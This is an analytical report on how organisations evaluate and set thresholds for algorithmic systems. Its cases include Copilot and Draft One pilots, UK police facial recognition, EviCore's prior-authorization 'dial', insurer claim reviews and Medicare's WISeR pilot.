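The estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI, which raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The analysts measured that interest after users had been working with Copilot for months, so the tool may have changed it. DWP acknowledged this problem, and also that it had given out licences first come, first served, often with a manager's involvement, rather than at random.

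### A randomised trial of police reports

Police departments in the United States heard similar claims about Draft One, a tool from the equipment maker Axon that drafts police reports from an officer's body-camera audio. Axon's publicity quoted an officer at a department testing the product who said it cut the time spent on reports by 82%. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), Axon said the tool saved each officer roughly an hour a day, giving a department an extra eight-hour shift for every eight officers using it.

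Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, where the police department wanted evidence before fully adopting the tool. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured time using the department's records of when each officer opened and submitted a report, rather than asking officers how much time they had saved. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and one of them worked for the department.

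Across 755 reports, the researchers found no significant difference in time. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes on an average of 111, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. That result alone doesn't rule out even Axon's figure of an 82% saving. The researchers had planned for report times to vary by about 47 minutes, but the actual variation was about ten times that. An officer who opened a report, answered a call and finished it hours later would have added a very long time to the data.

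A second analysis reduced the influence of these extreme cases by using the logarithm of each time. It estimated a 2% saving, with a plausible range from about 20% faster to 20% slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect. Adams and colleagues suggest that the tool may speed up the narrative but that officers still have to complete the rest of the report, such as separate entries for every witness and piece of evidence. They conclude that departments should expect no time savings. That is a little too strong, because the trial covered only one department and the range is wide, but the trial is good evidence against the advertised figure of 82%.

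*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey at the same department, in which 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. Some of them may have saved time while others lost it. But a pilot that relied on the survey alone would have looked like a success, and programmers have also thought AI was speeding them up when measurements suggested otherwise.

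Axon also commissioned a study of report quality, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, in which 24 outside experts rated 118 reports without knowing which half had been written with Draft One. The AI-assisted reports scored higher on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. But Axon selected the reports and did not ask the experts to rate their accuracy.

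A later study did measure accuracy. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology, 92 senior police officers rated 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They found no reliable difference in overall quality but judged the AI-assisted reports less accurate. Both studies used five measures, and after a strict correction for five tests, neither Axon's two favourable results nor the later study's unfavourable result on accuracy would be statistically significant. Accuracy still matters most because prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and a department that read only Axon's study would not have known to ask about it.

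### What a quick pilot can tell a buyer

Buyers have good reasons not to run every pilot as a scientific trial. Software changes quickly, and Microsoft added features to Copilot and renamed part of it during the three months of the British experiment. By the end of a two-year study, the product might no longer be on sale. Managers also have limited staff and money, and a trial that costs more than the licences makes little sense.

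Early users' impressions are informative too. In the business department's diaries, people were least satisfied with Copilot for slides and scheduling, where it also saved little or no time. Staff with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or dyslexia described help that an average of minutes saved would not have shown. Satisfaction also has value apart from time savings if it helps an employer keep its staff.

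Volunteers may also distort results less than expected. The business department found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and people picked at random. This is weak evidence, because the random group supplied only about 54 of the 300 diaries. Those who returned diaries may also have been the keener members of that group, since about one in six did so, compared with about one in three volunteers.

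Better evidence need not cost much more. The Government Digital Service had 20,000 licences to give out and far more civil servants who could have used them. It could have allocated some licences by lottery and sent the same survey to those who missed out, using them as a comparison group, or holdout. The answers would still have been self-reported, but the two groups would have been similar at the start.

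The results of a cheap pilot are also more reliable when they are disappointing, because selection, vendors' evidence and enthusiastic volunteers all tend to make a system look better than it is. A system that does badly despite these advantages is probably not worth buying, though there are exceptions, such as when new users are still learning. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The deputy chief said the department had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them, partly because officers had to check the drafts.

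## Where the threshold is set

An organisation that keeps a system after its pilot has to set a threshold. The invented benefits agency picked 70 without giving a reason. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing a threshold, and a small change to the rule shows how a need for visible results can move the threshold.

### The rule and what bends it

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a case is what the system is looking for. Acting on a true case brings a benefit *B*, acting on a false one does harm *C*, and leaving a case alone counts as zero. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

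*pB* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct action does good (*B* = 1 and *C* = 3), the threshold is 0.75, so the organisation should act only on cases that are at least 75% likely to be true.

Now suppose the person choosing the threshold also earns a credit, *J*, for every result they can show to management, right or wrong. The manager who counts all 500 flags as "fraud prevented" earns this kind of credit. Acting now brings *J* in every case, so the rule becomes:

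*p* ≥ (*C* − *J*)/(*B* + *C*)

With *J* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although the model and the cases are the same. The organisation now acts on a case that is 60% likely to be true, even though acting on such a case does more harm than good on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). If *J* rises to 3, the threshold reaches zero and the organisation acts on every case.

Other incentives can be added in the same way. In the table, *B* is still 1 and *C* is still 3, and *E* is the embarrassment that a false case causes the organisation.

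| What the decision-maker counts | Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All the benefit and all the harm | *C*/(*B* + *C*) | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a credit of 1 for every visible result | (*C* − *J*)/(*B* + *C*) | 0.50 |
| Only half the harm, because others bear the rest | ½*C*/(*B* + ½*C*) | 0.60 |
| Half the harm, plus a credit of 1 for every visible result | (½*C* − *J*)/(*B* + ½*C*) | 0.20 |
| All the harm, plus a credit of 1 for confirmed cases only | *C*/(*B* + *C* + *J*) | 0.60 |
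| All the harm, plus embarrassment of 4 for every false case | (*C* + *E*)/(*B* + *C* + *E*) | 0.875 |
| All the harm, embarrassment of 4 and a credit of 1 for every visible result | (*C* + *E* − *J*)/(*B* + *C* + *E*) | 0.75 |

Ignoring half the harm lowers the threshold only to 0.60 by itself, but to 0.20 when combined with the credit. A deployer that needs results and does not bear the harm its mistakes cause may therefore act on very weak evidence.

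Giving credit only for confirmed cases does less damage, because a false case then earns none. This depends on who confirms the cases. If reviewers wrongly confirm a quarter of the false cases, as the harsher reviewers in the benefits agency did, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.58.

Fear of embarrassment has the opposite effect. It raises the threshold to 0.875, so the organisation fails to act on many cases where it should. In the last row, the two pressures cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.75, so a sensible threshold does not prove that nobody had a stake in where it was set.

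The rule needs a real probability, which many systems do not produce. A face-matching score of 0.8 measures how similar two pictures are and does not mean there is an 80% chance they show the same person. The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. Sending a case to a reviewer does less harm than refusing a payment, so weaker evidence can justify it.

For the same reason, an outsider who sees a threshold fall from 0.75 to 0.50 cannot tell why. Someone may have started earning a credit of 1, *C* may have fallen from 3 to 1 because reviewers now catch most mistakes, or *B* may have risen to 3. British police and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, used arguments about *B* and *C* to defend a lower threshold for facial recognition.

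### The Police National Database

British police forces share records through the Police National Database, and since 2014 they have been able to search its photographs by face. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. Cognitec's software compares it with about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain, and lists the most similar ones. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, a trained operator then reviews the list and passes any match they confirm to an investigator, who must find other evidence before acting on it.

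In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person, or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced this bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

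Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, record the forces' view that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the following month.

Police made 252,798 retrospective searches (searches on pictures taken earlier) in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut searches with a possible match from about 11,800 a month to 2,950.

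Neither the council nor the Home Office has published how many correct leads the higher threshold lost. The share of searches that returned any faces fell from 56% to 14%, or by 42 in every 100. If 40 of those 42 had been returning only wrong faces, the higher threshold saved officers work and kept innocent people off the lists. If 30 had been returning the right face, it left 30 people unidentified. The fall is consistent with either. The police could have found out by running searches at both thresholds for old cases in which they had since identified the person.

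The Metropolitan Police publishes figures of this kind for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6. Live alerts are easier to check, because an officer can stop the person and ask who they are, while a lead from the national database may take weeks to follow up. Mistakes in live use are also more public. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the force after it detained him for 30 minutes because of a wrong match. The police therefore have more reason to fear embarrassment over a false alert in the street than over a wrong face in a list that only officers see.

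### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives some idea of how many correct matches are lost at a higher threshold. Its researchers photographed 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, it found the right person in 91.9% of searches and returned no false matches.

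In this test, a threshold high enough to remove every false match also removed about 8% of the correct ones. If real searches worked the same way, most of the leads that forces lost in 2024 would have been false matches. But the test photos were sharp and well framed. The correct face scores lower when the picture is a blurred still from a security camera, so a high threshold removes more correct matches. NPL warned that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. It is also not known whether the two thresholds police used in 2024 were close to those in the test.

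At a threshold of 0.8, the software made false matches, far more for some groups than for others. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a face.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Male | 1.5% |
| Female | 3.8% |
| Black male | 0.4% |
| Black female | 9.9% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
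| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that, at some settings, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is rough, because the test included only 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and the 0.04% rate for white people represents at most one false match. The gap between Black and white people was still statistically significant.

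Some differences between the groups remained at the higher threshold of 0.9, where the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed identification harms the investigation but not the person missed, while a false match affects someone whose photo is in the database and who may have nothing to do with the crime. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so a wrong face has many more chances to score above any given threshold.

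### The defence of the lower threshold

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It stressed that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. It also acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was. It must be below 0.9, because at 0.9 the software found only 91.9% of people.

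Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the council, defended the reversal in a statement quoted by DESIblitz, saying the decision was made "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". In the rule's terms, she was claiming that *B* is large. The Home Office argued in effect that *C* is small, because an operator and an investigator check every possible match. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

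A year later, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that these checks did not always work. According to the summary of its report in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. These findings weaken the argument that human checks make a low threshold safe, though they do not show how often the checks fail.

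Outsiders could not challenge the reversal when it happened because they did not know about the bias. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Until then, the lower threshold carried little risk of public embarrassment.

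The Home Office's longer-term answer was to replace the software. A better model can find more of the right people and fewer of the wrong ones, while moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. The ministry bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in police work in early 2026 before bringing it into use that year. NPL found no differences in its performance between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The Home Office said more cautiously that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", so police could still lose that advantage by choosing a different threshold.

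In November 2026, the inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and it is unclear whether the new one has replaced it. Updating the old software might also have helped. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, and the current version is 5.9. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company said its upgrades had "significantly minimized bias".

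Police still get many possible matches. Forces made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face-comparison software. The share was 56% before the threshold changed in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

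### Useful leads or a costly system

The police case shows that users' demand for results can move a threshold even when everyone involved knows about the errors. It is much weaker evidence that the need to justify a system can do the same. The forces argued that the searches had become less useful, and the published extracts do not mention the system's cost. The Home Office had bought the software, so the forces that complained had no purchase of their own to justify.

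Their complaint may also have been reasonable. Officers have to check every list, so false matches take up their time. If most leads had been worthless, forces would have had some reason to welcome the higher threshold. They wanted the old one back, which suggests that they found enough good leads to make the checking worthwhile. But officers do not suffer the harm that a wrong match does to the person they question, so their preference is a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

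Police also face pressure, largely unrelated to its price, to produce results from facial recognition. In 2025, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). This advice came after the reversal, so it cannot have caused it, but it gives forces a reason to keep the searches productive. Ministers argue for the technology by citing its visible successes. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the policing minister cited 127 arrests that followed from retrospective searches after the riots of summer 2024. Arrest counts do not include the people whom officers investigated by mistake.

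### EviCore's dial

More direct testimony about justification pressure comes from American health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval for a treatment before the insurer will pay for it. Many insurers pay EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna, to make these decisions for specialised and expensive procedures such as scans and cancer treatment. Its clients cover about 100 million people.

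ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and the Capitol Forum examined EviCore using internal documents and dozens of interviews. When a doctor's office submits a request, EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance that it will be approved. If the score is high enough, the request is approved automatically. Otherwise it goes to nurses and doctors, who compare it with the company's medical guidelines. The algorithm cannot deny requests, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

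Some insiders call the algorithm "the dial" because EviCore can change the score below which requests go to review. Former employees said the company could send reviewers everything that scored below 75%, or turn the dial up to 95%. Turning it up leads to more denials because more requests are reviewed.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 1,000 requests score below 75% and reviewers deny 25% of them. Another 3,000 score between 75% and 95%, and reviewers would deny 8% of those. Each denial saves the insurer $1,000, each review costs EviCore $15, and the insurer pays EviCore a flat fee of $150,000.

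| | Review below 75% | Review below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Requests denied | 250 | 490 |
| Requests reviewed, then approved | 750 | 3,510 |
| Insurer's savings | $250,000 | $490,000 |
| Savings per dollar of fee | $1.67 | $3.27 |
| EviCore's review costs | $15,000 | $60,000 |

In the example, denials almost double between the two threshold settings, though the model is no more accurate and the reviewers are no stricter. EviCore promised insurers a return of 3 to 1, so that they would spend $3 less on care and other costs for every $1 they paid the company. It keeps that promise at only one of the two settings.

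The 240 additional denials at the higher setting may all be correct under the guidelines, in which case the lower setting had been letting through treatment that the insurer should not have paid for. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on whose costs count. Each one saves $80 on average (8% of $1,000) and costs EviCore $15. But if waiting for a decision costs the patient and the doctor's office the equivalent of $100, the full cost is $115, which is more than the review saves. Reviews of requests that score below 75% save $250 each and are worthwhile either way. A company would therefore choose 95% if it ignored the cost of waiting and 75% if it included it.

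This calculation assumes that a denied treatment was unnecessary, which can be hard to establish. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination for John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio who was short of breath. He died of a cardiac arrest about three months after the first refusal. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about the case. Three thought the examination was appropriate, and one would have started with a different test. It is not known whether the dial's setting affected his requests. Experts can disagree about whether a denial was a mistake even when they have the whole file, whereas a face match is either the right person or not.

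### Adjusting it to keep a client

EviCore has two main types of contract. Under one, the insurer pays a flat rate for reviews. Under the other, a risk contract, EviCore pays the claims itself, as the benefits agency's vendor did when it bore the risk, and keeps any savings or splits them with the insurer. A former executive said profit margins on risk contracts were "exponentially higher".

EviCore has a different reason to turn the dial up under each contract. In the invented example, moving it from 75% to 95% under a risk contract saves another $240,000 and costs $45,000 in extra reviews, so profit is enough to explain the change. Under the flat fee, the same change costs EviCore $45,000 and brings in nothing at first. The company gains only if the insurer stays because of the better savings figure, so the motive for the change is mostly justification pressure.

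Several former employees said EviCore adjusted the algorithm, without telling clients, when it was not saving enough to demonstrate its value. One who worked on the technology said business leaders wanted to "provide evidence of a strong enough impact to justify the contracts". Another, from the radiation oncology programme, recalled executives asking staff to watch the guidelines more closely for a particular client because "we're not showing savings". ProPublica did not report which type of contract these clients had.

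Clients could also openly ask for more scrutiny. A former sales executive said insurers never explicitly demanded denials but asked about "controlling the spend". Another former employee said Aetna and Cigna requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to review. Aetna did not directly say whether it used such plans, and Cigna did not respond to questions about them.

EviCore also turned the dial down. When doctors or employers complained about high rejection rates, insurers could ask the company to approve more requests automatically, and it would. Complaints had the same effect as embarrassment in the threshold rule. If EviCore turned the dial up for clients who saved too little and down for clients who heard too many complaints, it probably wasn't basing the setting on an estimate of how many requests needed a doctor's attention.

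A Cigna spokesperson, responding on EviCore's behalf, said the company used algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. EviCore said it based decisions solely on its guidelines and did not interpret them differently for different clients. The spokesperson added that the teams responsible for algorithms and contracts worked separately from reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest. All of this could be true and the dial would still work as the former employees described. In the invented example, the algorithm only approves requests and the reviewers apply the same guidelines at both settings, but denials rise because more requests reach the reviewers.

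The former employees' account is plausible and fairly consistent, and five people described how the company could adjust the algorithm. But almost everyone ProPublica interviewed was anonymous, and former employees may have grievances or remember selectively. A log of the dial's settings alongside the dates of contract renewals would be much stronger evidence. Denial rates are only weak evidence. From 2021, EviCore fully or partly denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, compared with about 7% in 2022 for Medicare Advantage, the private plans available to older Americans within Medicare. But EviCore handles unusually expensive procedures, so its rate might be higher at any setting.

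Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told ProPublica that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards. He was more concerned about contracts that reward a company for reducing payments, because the law requires the company to assess requests objectively.

EviCore could show clients savings from fewer requests by doctors as well as from denials. At a 2019 meeting with Vermont's Medicaid programme, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, the company reported that its quarterly denial rate for heart scans had varied between 6.1% and almost 15%. Its slides also showed that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16%, to 3,629, and cardiology requests by 38% in a little over a year.

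EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order fewer inappropriate procedures once they know the latest evidence. Doctors say some of them give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company is too much trouble. The savings figure is the same in both cases, and an unsubmitted request leaves no file for an auditor to check. Vermont said it did not believe EviCore had made unfair recommendations. It later ended the contract because it had decided to stop requiring prior authorization for advanced scans.

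## Human review of insurance claims when pay depends on savings

EviCore's dial determines how many requests reach a nurse or doctor, but not how carefully the reviewer reads each one. Insurers often point to these reviewers when accused of letting software refuse care. But reviewers can correct a wrong recommendation only if they have time to read the file and are free to disagree. Journalists have reported that one large American insurer gave its doctors almost no time to read files, and that another set targets for agreeing with an algorithm.

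### Seconds per claim and days per stay

In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system used by Cigna, EviCore's owner. PxDx checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors for those two months.

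Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool rather than AI, and that it denied nobody care because it ran after treatment, though the patient could still receive the bill. Nobody can spot an unusual case in a second, although checking a mismatch between two codes may take less thought than judging how fast someone will recover. Patients sued Cigna in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

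Targets can have the same effect on reviewers who do have time. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage insurers, and UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these, bought it in 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to forecast how long a patient will need care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) is a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on documents from three large insurers. It describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, for whom the algorithm projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

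A forecast like this can be right on average and still be wrong for many patients. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. On a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an employee's average rather than to every stay, the employee could extend a stay for a slow recovery but had to offset it with a shorter one. Either way, staff were under instructions to match the forecast, so their close agreement with it would be weak evidence that it was right.

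UnitedHealth has said that it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. It also told Senate staff that the algorithm did not determine the outcome of requests for admission to a facility. Families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota in 2023, and in 2025 a judge dismissed some of their claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in spring 2026. UnitedHealth had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict, according to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post by the vendor Artificer Health that seems to misname the case.

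Many insurers share EviCore's rule that only a person can issue a denial, which protects patients from fully automatic refusals. But reviewers then mostly see cases the system has already marked as doubtful, so it is hard to distinguish a reviewer who refuses nearly everything from one who is agreeing with a good system. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can distinguish them because it hides the model's score from reviewers and mixes in control cases.

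An email from a manager at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, shows how the problem can get worse. It was about "unnecessary" referrals to the company's doctors, and Senate staff read it as tying the success of the referral process to how often those doctors denied requests. By that measure, a doctor's approval would mean that the referral was unnecessary.

### What insurers expected to save

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 on average for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, and about $1,900 for thirty days of visits at home. An insurer that sends a patient home instead of to a facility could save more than $12,000, though it may negotiate different prices.

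In an internal presentation in October 2022, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions, across all its lines of business, had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. It expected to save at most $13.3 million in staff time by automating up to 174,000 approvals, or about $76 each. A denial was therefore worth roughly 145 times as much as an automated approval, so the cost of having a doctor sign each denial hardly matters.

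Such estimates make it harder for a company to loosen its rules. CVS considered reducing the number of treatments that needed prior authorization, but set the plan aside because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". In April 2021, with its Medicare Advantage division under pressure to cut costs, CVS began using an AI programme to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4m a year, but within seven months it was projecting savings of more than $77m over three years from an expanded version. Profit alone could explain these decisions, but the programme's managers also had a projection to meet.

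CVS's denial rate for care after a hospital stay remained fairly stable from 2019 to 2022. But the number of these requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. An insurer can deny more care by reviewing more requests, without becoming stricter with each one, as EviCore could by turning its dial.

At UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, the denial rate itself rose, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found:

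| Prior authorization requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The figure in the middle row had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021. During 2021, UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth. That year, one of its committees also tentatively approved a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to committee minutes, tests of the model had led to faster reviews and more denials.

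According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, since a better tool can find more requests that break the rules. The timing does not show the cause, because the denial rate had started rising before 2021 and two changes then overlapped. An insurer can also deny more requests without AI. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for weeks, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. Humana had trained its reviewers on how to handle those requests, and Senate staff could not determine how much it used automation.

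### Denials that nobody appeals

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff met to discuss using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The aim, according to an email, was to make the correct decision early. Senate staff suspected that the company was more interested in the cases likely to be appealed than in wrongful denials generally. If an insurer corrects only the wrongful denials that patients will appeal, it loses fewer appeals, but patients who don't appeal are still wrongly denied.

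Few people challenge a denial. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined requests made to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. So for every 1,000 requests, the insurers issued 120 denials, of which about 98 were never appealed, and they reversed about 21 of the roughly 22 that were.

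The 95% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show how many of all the denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal may include documents that were missing from the first request. The claim in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time has the same weakness, because it also relies on appealed denials. A sample drawn from all denials gives a better estimate. When the inspector general examined such a sample from 2019, covering many kinds of care, 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That figure may not apply to skilled nursing in 2024, but it shows how much appeals can overstate the share of denials that are wrong.

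Appeals also do little to deter mistaken denials. An insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only for the care it should have approved at the start, plus the cost of handling the appeal, and it keeps the whole saving if nobody appeals. Hospital patients who need a place in a nursing facility within the week may have no time to appeal, and some will go home or pay for the place themselves.

NaviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials its members appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues). A company that reverses almost every appealed denial is either denying requests too readily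 or deciding without the documents it needs.

The pattern was weaker for more intensive care. NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. But the inspector general found in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that insurers as a group reversed only 36% and 43% of appealed denials for these services, respectively. None of these figures shows how many denials an algorithm influenced.

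The industry disputes the inspector general's findings. In MedCity News (2026), the head of Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group, pointed out that the data were from 2024 and that insurers had since dropped more than 15% of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. These objections may be fair, but they don't explain why insurers reversed so many of their own decisions.

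### Medicare pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, it began a six-year pilot of such reviews, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service that Medicare believes doctors overuse or bill for fraudulently, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval first or treat the patient and face a review before payment. In each state, one technology company does the reviews with the help of AI.

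The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays these companies a share of savings. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The share can be up to 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

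Health economists writing in The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026) see one advantage in paying the companies a fixed percentage of savings. Medicare can never pay them more than it saves, and it can see what it saved more easily than in Medicare Advantage.

CMS also added safeguards. A licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse a request. The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. CMS audits the companies' decisions and can remove a company from the pilot, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

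The financial safeguards are weaker than they sound. A low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records EFF obtained by suing CMS. Suppose a company receives 20% of savings and earns $200,000 by correctly refusing 1,000 treatments that cost $1,000 each. It also refuses some treatments that Medicare should cover, and doctors get 17% of those refusals reversed, about the same share as for skilled nursing denials in Medicare Advantage. The company earns an average of $166 from each wrongful refusal. The table shows its pay if the wrongful refusals do not affect its quality score, and if they reduce it to the lowest score.

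| Wrongful refusals | Pay with no quality cut | Pay with a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | – |
| 100 | $216,600 | $194,940 |
| 300 | $249,800 | $224,820 |

The quality cut would deter a company from making 100 wrongful refusals if auditors noticed them. Beyond about 134 wrongful refusals, the company would earn more than an honest competitor even with the lowest score. The appeal rule alone cannot make a wrongful refusal unprofitable, because it only takes back what the company earned from that case. To remove the gain in this example, CMS would have to charge the company almost another $1,000 for every refusal that doctors got reversed. The real incentive to refuse claims wrongly may be weaker, because unlimited resubmission could reverse many more refusals and a company that CMS removes loses all its future income.

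The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over the selected claims to the companies, because Medicare's regular contractors must follow the companies' decisions. GAO added that the use of AI and the way CMS pays the companies could affect which claims Medicare approves, though the actual effect was still unclear. It therefore said CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. The health department had argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers.

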